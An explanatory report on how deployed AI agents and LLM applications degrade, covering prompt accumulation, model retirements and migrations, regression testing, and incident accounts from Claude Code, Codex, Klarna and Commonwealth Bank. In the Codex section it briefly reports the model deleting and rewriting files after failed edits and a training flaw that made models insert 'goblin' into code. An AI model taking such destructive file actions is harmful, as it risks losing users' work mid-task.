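Suppose a customer-service agent's prompt starts with ten instructions. In March the agent tries to pay a refund to an expired card, and a developer adds a line telling it to offer store credit instead. In May customers complain about vouchers, and a manager adds that the agent must never offer store credit to someone who asks for money. A customer with an expired card who wants her money back now falls under both rules, and the agent may not follow the same one every time. By December the prompt has forty instructions, and the number of pairs that could conflict has grown from 45 to 780.

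The developer who wrote the March line has left. Deleting the line might bring back a failure that nobody remembers, and keeping it does almost no harm, so the shop leaves it in. In January a colleague shortens the whole prompt and drops the line by accident. The agent starts sending refunds to expired cards again, and the shop finds out from customers because it never saved those cases as a test.

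*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 active public projects and found that 30.1% of the edits added something and 8.8% removed something. For instructions and constraints, additions outnumbered removals by about four to one. About 60% of the commits (saved sets of changes) that altered a prompt were part of building a new feature, and 19% fixed a bug. Prompts may therefore grow mainly because the software does more, although the researchers sorted the commits with a kind of method that is only about 51% accurate.

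Developers rarely documented their prompt changes. Of 931 commit messages, 204 mentioned the prompt, and only 62 gave any detail. Few changes introduced contradictions, with 15 confirmed cases, or 1.2% of the changes. One prompt contained an instruction to give chapters a meaningful length and a later one to keep them short. If every change carried that 1.2% risk and nobody fixed the contradictions, a prompt would have an even chance of containing one after 58 changes. The true rate may be higher, because the language model that did the first screening could have missed some.

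Instruction files for coding agents change often too. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that developers modified 59% to 67% of these files in more than one commit. The companies that make coding agents also keep rewriting their own instructions, which most users never see. For *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), Paixão, Tavares and colleagues captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. Between the earliest and latest releases, the request became 7.8 times as long in OpenAI's Codex, 4.5 times in Alibaba's Qwen Code, 2.3 times in Claude Code and 1.4 times in Google's Gemini CLI, but shrank by almost a quarter in OpenCode.

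These developers, however, also removed instructions, cutting 2,751 passages while adding 3,108. In Claude Code and Qwen Code, most of the growth came from tool descriptions. Their records are better than those in the earlier study but still incomplete. For the four agents with public code, only 48% of the changes came with a reason for the new wording itself.

### From debt to decline

Even a messy prompt will work as well next month as it does today if nobody edits it and the model, tools and requests stay the same. Technical debt causes problems when something changes, because it makes a harmful edit more likely and a repair slower. It should therefore lead to sudden failures more often than a steady decline. Sculley and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

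Few researchers have measured how an agent's output changes as its instructions accumulate. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to compare results before and after documented prompt changes, but only 7 of 101 projects had suitable tests or example inputs. The output changed as intended in four of the seven, stayed the same in two and changed in an unintended way in one.

*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers much better evidence. It compares the first and last versions of 2,608 Skills, instruction files that tell a coding agent how a project works. Of these, 60% had become longer and 24% shorter, with a median growth of only 18 words. The researchers also wrote requests to which a particular rule applied, and checked whether the answers contained the right command or file name. Adding a rule raised compliance with it by an average of 41 percentage points across 16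 open models. In tests of eight models, deleting a rule lowered compliance by 27 to 33 points.

A test of whether new text crowds out old rules used 1,349 requests that depended on a line left unchanged while the rest of the file changed. Growth around that line had no detectable effect. But the benefit of a new rule shrank from 42 points to 27 once the file filled three quarters of the model's usable input. Some models also used a new rule's command or file name 2 to 6 points more often in requests that didn't need it.

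These results count against the idea that every added instruction makes an agent slightly worse at following the others. But the typical Skill had been revised only twice, the 16 models were small, and the test didn't cover rules that contradict each other. The study also suggests that the shop's staff have some reason to hesitate before deleting anything. When maintainers removed a line because it duplicated another, compliance still fell by 12 points, although there were only 27 such cases.

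Longer instructions may raise costs more than they reduce quality. Paixão and colleagues cite a study that ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model. The amount of text processed per task rose by about 70%, with no matching gain in the share of tasks solved. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) describes research at ETH Zurich in which instruction files raised costs by over 20% and tended to reduce success. Wang and colleagues, summarising what appears to be the same research, say only that the files don't generally raise success.

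Counts of admitted debt are incomplete because they include only what developers noticed and chose to write down. A careful team may leave more TODO comments than a careless one. Dingler argues that most prompt debt is silent because developers skip tests, since every run costs money, and without tests they can't see what is going wrong. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure silent debt.

Other research on technical debt doesn't show that debt harms performance either. In *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems*, Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 studies of algorithm debt, which they define partly by its harm to a model's performance, so finding more of it can't show that it causes the harm. In *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025) asked nine practitioners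 which shortcuts lead to debt, but didn't measure the debt's effects. More direct evidence may come from *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026), which sets out a plan to compare changes in instruction files with the code that agents write.

Some debt is also worth taking on for speed, and Sculley and colleagues write that "Not all debt is bad". Suppose the shop can build a rough refund agent in one week or a clean, well-tested one in three, and the rough one will need four weeks of repairs if it goes into production. If the chance of that is p, the rough version takes 1 + 4p weeks on average, which is less than three when p is below one half. At a company like Wood Mackenzie, where 12% of proofs of concept went on to wide use, the average would be about a week and a half.

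Early technical debt doesn't necessarily stop a system from staying in use. Arpteg and colleagues describe a neural network that has valued property for Swedish banks for more than ten years, although it first drew its data from a large collection of old scripts. They don't report how its accuracy changed over that time.

The calculation for the refund agent assumes the shop spends the four weeks on repairs. Sculley and colleagues warn that teams under time pressure may put a prototype into production as it is. The better the pilot goes, the sooner the manager will want to launch, and the harder it will be to justify a month's work on an agent that already seems to work.

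## When the provider updates or retires the model

A company can postpone most changes to a messy agent, but not the loss of its language model. Developers download a copy of an ordinary software library and can keep running it for years. Before its makers remove a function, they usually warn developers and keep it working for several more releases. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) contrasts this with a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. The refund agent sends its requests there through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's. Once the provider retires the model, those requests fail, and the shop has no old copy to run instead.

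Some developers, however, publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a company that downloads them can keep using the same version. OpenAI may also sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

A provider can also change a model without retiring it. Many models have a dated name, which refers to one fixed version, and a general name, which the provider can redirect to a newer version. A business that uses the general name may get a different model without changing its code. Using the dated name prevents this, but that name stops working when the provider retires the version. Even a fixed version can perform worse for a while if the provider makes a mistake in running it, and providers have sometimes admitted to such mistakes.

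### Notice periods

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and shut the model down on 30 November, 14 months after the date in its full name. A shop that launched an agent on that model in June would have had to replace the model within six months. Claude Opus 4.5 will follow on 22 January 2027, after 60 days' notice. For newer models, Anthropic gives a date before which it doesn't expect to retire them. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027.

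OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets minimum notice periods of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. But on 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave only three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and its list of retirements doesn't explain why. One developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". According to Kim, Google publishes the earliest possible shutdown date when it releases a model and sets the exact date later.

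How much notice users get also depends on who sells access to the model. On Microsoft's cloud service, the standard retirement date is 18 months after launch. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its coding assistant, Copilot, 25 days to stop using a model that OpenAI's own API would offer for another seven months. When OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, it gave users 15 days' notice and left the API unchanged.

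Moving to a new model may take more than replacing the old model's name in the code. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, so a request written for an older model can fail even after the name is updated. Providers also withdraw tools. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, which developers used to test models on their own cases, to close on 30 November 2026. A company that kept its tests there had to move them just before several OpenAI models were due to be retired.

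### What developers did when models disappeared

Kim searched GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, for commits from 2024 to September 2026 whose messages contained both the name of a retired model or service and a word such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of the commits to a particular retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned models or services that had already shut down.

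Two people then read a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed that only 62% were migrations away from the retired model. Many of the others updated a list of models or moved an application onto the retired model. These false matches were more common before the shutdown dates, and correcting for this raised the share of migrations made after shutdown from 72% to an estimated 82%. Only 9% of the late migrations happened within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

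For most of these late migrations, the sample doesn't support the claim in Kim's abstract that the application had already started failing. The two readers classed 40% of the genuine migrations after shutdown as repairs to a production system, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. So roughly a third of all genuine migrations (40% of 82%) were repairs made after a shutdown. The true share could be higher, because developers don't always describe the fault they are fixing. But some applications were probably not in use, and some models may have kept working for a while after their official shutdown date.

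The study leaves out applications that never migrated. Their developers have probably abandoned many of them, but some may still be running without a working model, and counting those would raise the share of failures. The search also misses developers who moved to a better model long before the retirement notice or didn't name the old one in their message. Including them would lower the share of late migrations. Companies keep most of their code private, so the figures are weak evidence of how a company with paying customers and a full-time developer would respond.

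Longer notice was associated with earlier migration. Kim estimates that 89% of migrations away from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, came after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building agents, had a year's notice, and the share was 13% according to the abstract and 14% according to the detailed results. The table covers retirements with a known notice period and at least 50 matched commits, and its figures are not corrected for false matches.

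| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Commits | Made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 92 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
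| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice reduces the odds of a late migration by 61% to 65%. The relationship looks less regular in the table, because most developers were late even with six or seven months' notice. Unlike the other entries, the Assistants API required developers to rewrite code instead of changing a name, which may have prompted them to plan ahead. It also shut down on 26 August 2026, about a month before Kim's data end, so most late migrations had not happened yet. If only 27% of them came in the first month, as in the study as a whole, the final share of late migrations would be about 37%, still far below the other figures in the table.

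In the 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, the same share of migrations, 73%, came after shutdown the first time and in later rounds, although the later fixes came sooner. Popular projects migrated no earlier than obscure ones. Migrations were late about as often in projects that already had a software layer for switching models easily (70%) as in projects without one (72%).

Most of the changes were small. In 94% of migrations, developers had to edit the program itself because they had written the model's name directly into it. The median number of added lines was 6 for applications that only sent prompts to a model, 63 for agents and others that used tools, 155 for those that searched documents, and 693 for those that used a fine-tuned model, one with extra training on the developer's own examples. The last figure comes from only 62 commits. Among the migrations that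 the two readers confirmed as genuine, the medians for the three more complex kinds were between 224 and 411 lines, so an agent may need more work than adding 63 lines.

When a model disappears, an application usually stops with an error that somebody notices. But in 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%), the application had failed silently. Programmers often write code that catches an error and substitutes a harmless answer so that users don't see a crash. One dog-breed identification app answered "Golden Retriever" every time after it lost its model. One developer found that "AI analysis had been failing silently in production" for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash.

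The refund agent could fail in this way if it used a second model to check photographs of damaged goods. If the provider retired that model and the code recorded "no damage visible" whenever it got no answer, the agent would refuse every claim that depended on a photograph and handle all other requests as before. The manager would see a moderate fall in the success rate and might blame the main model or the customers.

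### How a better model breaks a working application

Even a company that migrates on time can lose quality, because it has usually tailored its instructions to the old model. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe how this happened at their company, Tursio. Its software lets business users search databases by asking questions in plain English, and makes an average of 33 calls to language models to turn each question into database operations. Tursio built the software on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI retired that model with a year's notice, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI soon retired with three months' notice. Tursio then moved to GPT-4.1.

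With the original prompts, the software passed 100% of Tursio's tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The original prompt for one step consisted of a few short sentences telling the model to extract the filters from a question, followed by examples. GPT-4-32k had filled in steps the prompt didn't mention, but GPT-4.1 followed the prompt more literally and left some out, such as sorting results by date when a question mentioned "the last three months". Both newer models could misread a column named TIMES_LATE as a time. GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's program could not process.

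OpenAI had warned developers in its GPT-4.1 guide that the model follows instructions more closely than its predecessors and infers fewer unstated rules, so prompts written for other models may need changes. Tursio's developers rewrote their prompts with explicit rules, a fixed output format and new examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page.

Tursio's developers had adjusted the prompts until the old model, GPT-4-32k, passed the whole suite, so its 100% doesn't show that it was better, and any other model was likely to do worse at first. They then adjusted the prompts until GPT-4.1 passed, which makes the second 100% just as weak a guide to performance on new questions. Tripathi and colleagues recognise that such tests protect only the existing workload, and they put together 110 further questions based on real use, but they don't report how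 each model scored on those.

Tursio's first migration took a couple of months. The company expects later ones to take a couple of weeks because it now has a procedure and a larger set of tests. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before it retires a model, so a company starting from scratch and working at the speed of Tursio's first migration would finish at about the time the old model was retired.

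### The 2023 dispute about ChatGPT

The same confusion between a worse model and a changed one caused a public dispute in 2023, when many users complained that ChatGPT was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on identical tasks. The June version of GPT-4 scored far lower at recognising prime numbers, and much less of its code ran without editing. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model less capable.

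Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the paper had shown a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Every number in the prime test was prime. The March version usually answered that a number was prime and the June version usually answered that it wasn't, so the score fell sharply even though neither version was good at telling primes from other numbers. The newer version also put formatting marks around its code, and the test ran the output with those marks, so correct code failed.

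The new marks will still break a company's production software if it expects bare code. But the company can strip the marks or rewrite the prompt, as Tursio did, whereas a model that has lost an ability needs replacing.

### Regressions behind a higher average

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) more carefully compared three later OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions on specialist knowledge, difficult mathematics and instruction following, repeating each question 50 times with the same request settings. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. The method produced almost no false alarms when they tested it by randomly shuffling answers between models.

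Xu and Wu compared three pairs of models on three tests, for nine comparisons. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose by 2.3 points on the knowledge test, 7.3 on mathematics and 1.9 on instructions, but the newer model did reliably worse on 5.0%, 6.0% and 8.3% of the questions, respectively. Across the six comparisons where the average rose, performance got worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. Performance still improved on some questions in the three comparisons where the average fell.

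Suppose the refund agent's new model gets 282 of the 300 saved pilot requests right, up from 276. It might have fixed 15 old failures and introduced 9 new ones. At 10,000 requests a month, errors would fall from 800 to 600, but 300 of those 600 would be on requests the old model would have handled correctly. Staff who had learned the old model's weak points would find errors in types of request they had stopped checking. They could honestly report that the agent had got worse, while the manager's figures showed an improvement.

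Xu and Wu's percentages are probably too high for routine work. They chose tests on which the models were often inconsistent and rejected others, including one where the models were inconsistent on only 7% of the questions in a trial sample. An agent that handles simple returns correctly almost every time has fewer borderline cases whose outcome a new model could change.

Formatting also mattered, as it had in 2023. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored superficial formatting differences. The full drop could affect a shop that uses software to read the replies, even though customers reading them would hardly notice the change.

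Running each saved request once on the old model and once on the new one is a poor way to find regressions. When Xu and Wu picked a single answer per question from each model, 175 cases went from right to wrong across the nine comparisons, but only 87 of these were reliable regressions. This method also missed 115 of the 202 regressions found in the full data. Repeating 300 requests 50 times on two models takes 30,000 runs, which may be too expensive for a small company. Such a company could run every request a few times on each model, then do more runs only for those whose results seem to have changed.

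The choice of test cases matters as well. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that needed repair after updates to ordinary software such as the Python programming language. Checks on typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the release notes, reduced this to 6.5%. The researchers constructed the list of possible repairs, so the percentages don't show how often developers make such mistakes. A team could do the same by reading the provider's migration guide and writing a test for each change it mentions. This would probably catch fewer problems than it does with ordinary software, because a provider can't list every way a new language model behaves differently.

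Another idea is to predict which requests the new model will get wrong and send those to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested possible warning signs on six updates of small open models. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence worked well if the researchers already knew that the old model had answered correctly, with an AUROC of 0.82–0.85 on the larger of two tests. A live system wouldn't know that, and without this knowledge the AUROC fell to 0.59–0.63. Measures of how much the two models' outputs differed were more useful for code and harder mathematics, but no sign worked best for every task and update.

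Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of three programming problems out of 164. In the other two, the old model's mistakes on questions the new one could answer largely cancelled out the benefit. Some of the warning signs require access to a model's internal calculations, which users of hosted models don't have. Some teams run an old model beside a new one for a while, but if the old model is hosted, they can do this only until its retirement date.

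## Published accounts of deployments that went wrong

When an AI system fails at a company, outsiders usually learn about it from the company's own explanation, or from the customers, journalists and unions who dispute it. The best documented recent cases include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents whose makers published technical accounts of what their engineers found. The payments company Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had well-known trouble with automated customer service, but the public record of those cases mostly covers costs and jobs. Only some of these accounts describe a system that got worse.

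### Claude Code, spring 2026

In March 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain that its work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in late April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around its models. The changes also affected Claude Cowork, a related product, and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents. Businesses that called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

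One change was to reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic had set the default to "high" in February, but some users then waited so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. On 4 March the company lowered the default to "medium", which in its own tests gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the setting, but most people kept it at "medium", and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

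Anthropic knew from the tests to expect this loss of quality, but misjudged how much users would mind. The company writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. The model itself had not changed, but the company knowingly chose a default that made its answers slightly worse.

A bug caused the second problem. While Claude works on a program, it writes down its reasoning, and the software normally sends this reasoning back to the model with each new request so that the model has a record of why it made earlier edits. Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache, to avoid reprocessing the same text. If the user takes a long break, the servers discard the cache and must process the whole conversation again when the user returns. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to reduce that processing. After an hour without activity, the software was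 supposed to delete the old reasoning once and then carry on as before.

Instead, it deleted the old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose a programmer asks Claude to repair a payment system, takes a ninety-minute lunch and then continues. Claude can still see which files it changed, but it soon loses its reasons for changing them, so it may repeat a search or undo its own repair. If the programmer sends a message while Claude is using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappears. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also made the cached copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

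The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product daily. It appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, a wait that few tests are likely to include. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Engineers therefore failed to reproduce it even when they tried the version customers had.

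Engineers worked from user reports, some sent with the program's feedback command and others posted online with specific examples that the engineers could reproduce. Anthropic still needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and it released the fix on 10 April, 15 days after introducing the bug. The company later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again, using two models with access to all the relevant code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't.

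Anthropic hasn't published the share of requests affected, but such a bug can easily go unnoticed in overall figures. If 5% of sessions included an hour's break, and success in those sessions fell from 80% to 60%, the overall rate would fall only from 80% to 79%. But a programmer who resumed a morning session after lunch every day would find the agent much worse each afternoon.

The last change was a line in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every request. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of testing and released the line with the new model on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. On one of these tests,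 both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 performed 3% worse with the line included, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

A drop of that size is hard to detect. If success falls from 80% to 77%, a company needs about 2,900 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It needs fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. Anthropic ran several tests and reported the one that showed a drop, so chance may have contributed to the result, though that is less likely because both models did worse.

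The three problems started and ended at different times. Two overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none was active between 10 and 16 April. A user who took no long breaks might have noticed a decline in early March, a recovery in April and another decline a week or so later, while a colleague noticed a different pattern. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could hardly distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

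Complaints can also continue after a repair. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the discontent on 14 April, after Anthropic had dealt with two of the problems and before it caused the third. Some users had lost patience by the time Anthropic gave its explanation. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". One user thanked Anthropic for the post-mortem but remained distrustful.

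Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact version customers get, to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever the system prompt changes, and to introduce risky changes gradually. Introducing changes gradually would help with bugs like the one in March, because the company could compare users with and without the change.

### Codex, autumn 2025

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, half a year earlier, with a less clear result. In the weeks after it released the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025, more and more people said publicly that Codex was performing worse. OpenAI's main product metrics and its employees' own experience showed no problem, but the company still assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time. On 31 October, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team had found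 no single large fault that could explain a steady decline.

The engineers first made their use of Codex more like that of customers. All employees switched to the public set-up, and the team removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on for some users and off for others. A new feedback command let engineers trace a complaint to the machine that had produced the answer, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They also built statistical models to check whether people stopped using Codex more often with a particular software version, operating system or type of hardware.

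Much of this search found no problems. Tests on every version since 0.40 showed no loss of performance, and neither two months of prompt changes nor the web search feature had done any harm. The team reviewed over 100 changes to the interface between Codex and the model. The only difference it found in what the model received was two extra line breaks around the list of tools, which didn't affect the results.

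But the team found several smaller problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it. When an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and rewrote it, which was risky if something interrupted it between the two steps. A bug in the code that controls the form of the model's output could make the model switch languages mid-answer, and one English explanation of a program ended in Korean. OpenAI estimates that this bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In a million sessions, that could still mean nearly 2,500 affected sessions, enough to produce many complaints online.

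People had also changed how they used Codex. More sessions relied on compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has nearly reached its maximum length and continues from the summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that accuracy fell as a session went through more compactions. This fits the experiments in which agents lost details by summarising old conversations. The company changed the software to avoid summarising summaries, and advised users to keep conversations short. Users had also connected more MCP tools, and simpler set-ups did better in OpenAI's tests.

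So a programmer whose sessions now went through three compactions instead of none could truthfully report that Codex had become less reliable, even if each version was as good as the one before. But the typical session hadn't become much longer, since the number of turns and the amount of text per session had stayed fairly steady over the preceding weeks. OpenAI also doesn't estimate how much compaction or extra tools lowered performance across all users, so nobody outside the company can check whether these effects were large enough to explain the complaints.

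The investigation also missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes a security measure that OpenAI's developers added to Codex on 30 September 2025 and released the next day in version 0.43.0. Codex often starts other programs, for example to test code it has written. These programs need the user's environment variables, which tell them things like where to find the software they depend on. After the change, some programs started by Codex no longer had the same environment variables as programs the user started by hand.

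Fitch, a developer outside OpenAI, explains that the affected programs gave no obvious error message because they quietly fell back on an alternative, so a user might notice only that Codex felt slow. The fault appeared only in the released version and only on computers set up in certain ways. Fitch reported it on 8 January 2026, with its cause, a way to reproduce it and measurements of its effect. The repair came the next day, 100 days after the faulty release. This is Fitch's own account, but he links to the report and the repair in Codex's public records.

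OpenAI's tests in October covered every version since 0.40, including those with this fault. The tests probably ran on computers where it didn't appear. The fault may have added to the complaints in October, but it can't have caused those from September, which were made before it was released.

*The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a problem that became public the following spring. On 28 April, the Google engineer Barron Roth noticed that Codex kept putting the word "goblin" into code comments and variable names. Two days later, OpenAI explained that the habit came from mistakes in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for some outputs over others, and had affected every model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. The models already had the habit when customers received them. A company that compared GPT-5.5 only with its predecessor might have found nothing unusual,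 because both had the same fault.

### Klarna's customer-service assistant

Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay for purchases later. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats and that the company expected it to bring a $40 million improvement. In its first month the assistant had 2.3 million chats and resolved them in under two minutes on average.

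In May 2025, Klarna began recruiting people again. The trade publication CX Dive reported that the company wanted customers always to be able to speak to a person, and that it was testing a service staffed by remote workers with flexible hours. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising its customer service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". The case has become a standard example of AI failing after a promising start.

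However, Klarna kept the assistant, which still handled two-thirds of enquiries. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first" and still wasn't replacing most employees who left. In an interview quoted by OODA Loop, Siemiatkowski insisted that the headlines about a retreat were wrong. He said the new recruits would take over harder conversations that Klarna had previously outsourced, and that the company was also giving AI more work. According to the interview, the assistant had also improved since its pilot, when it couldn't tell customers why Klarna had refused them certain services.

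It is unclear whether the quality of the assistant's answers fell. Klarna said response times had improved by 82% since launch and customers came back with the same problem 25% less often. It also reported no drop in customer satisfaction after the launch, and later claimed that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff. But Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive in November 2025 that customers complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't deal with more complicated questions.

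Both accounts could be true. If satisfaction rose by 2 points on the 90% of questions that were simple and fell by 18 points on the rest, the average would stay the same. The assistant would have had this weakness from its first day, and Klarna couldn't have detected it by measuring speed and volume. Siemiatkowski's remark about quality fits this explanation better than it fits a gradual decline, because he blames how Klarna set up the service.

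The company's workload figures don't show a trend either. In early 2024, Klarna equated 2.3 million chats a month with the work of 700 people, or about 3,300 chats each. In the later interview, Siemiatkowski equated 1.3 million "errands" a month with the work of 800 people, or about 1,600 each. The later monthly total is about 43% lower, yet the number of workers is higher. An errand may involve several chats, or Klarna may have changed its method.

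Klarna's costs are also easy to misread. By November 2025, the company said that the assistant did the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million. Its spending on customer service and operations had still risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year, but its active users had increased by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%.

Sources disagree about whether Klarna's assistant led to layoffs. CX Dive writes that Klarna laid off workers when it introduced the assistant. Mitchell (2026), in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, reports Siemiatkowski's claim that nobody at Klarna lost a job, because the company outsourced less and didn't replace people who left. Mitchell also notes that Klarna has deleted its 2024 press release about the 700 workers. In the same podcast interview, Siemiatkowski said that the company had "focused too much on cost" and was now recruiting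 enthusiastic customers as part-time service staff. Klarna is still expanding its use of AI. Its *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a personal assistant in November that can shop for customers and deal with returns.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Events moved much faster at the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bank introduced an automated voice system on its enquiries line in June 2025. The system asks callers what they need and passes them to a suitable specialist where necessary, so it did less than most of the agents in this report. The bank said the system made getting help easier and faster.

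In July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer-service jobs. It claimed that the voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff told their union that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the job cuts and apologised.

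The bank explained the mistake in a statement to Information Age, saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* reports a more specific admission, that management hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* cites the Australian Financial Review for the bank's concession that calls had risen.

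The claimed saving of 2,000 calls a week was small for a bank of this size. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) puts the contact centre's traffic at about 50,000 phone calls a day. If that also held in mid-2025 and the lines were open every day, the saving would be less than 0.6% of all calls. Normal weekly variation could easily hide a saving of that size or produce one by chance. If the bank's 2,400 contact-centre staff shared the calls equally, 2,000 fewer a week would save the work of about 14 people. The bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on, so 14 could be too low, but the published figures don't show how the bank arrived at 45.

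None of this shows that the voice bot got worse. It may have routed callers as well in August as in June, and calls may have risen for unrelated reasons. The bank was wrong to make a permanent decision on a month or two of evidence. Comparing callers who reached the bot with similar callers who didn't would have separated its effect from changes in demand.

The bank is still automating customer service. By July 2026 it had moved to a new system, built with Microsoft, that sends sensitive cases to people. The bank says that 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. That figure can't show whether the voice bot improved, because it comes from a different system and uses a different measure.

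### What companies publish and what they leave out

The organisations involved decide what becomes public. Anthropic gave exact dates and the wording of the harmful instruction, but not the number of affected users. OpenAI gave a percentage for the language bug but no test scores. According to the union, the Commonwealth Bank refused to be open about its call volumes. Companies may also be more willing to disclose a fault they have repaired than one they still can't explain.

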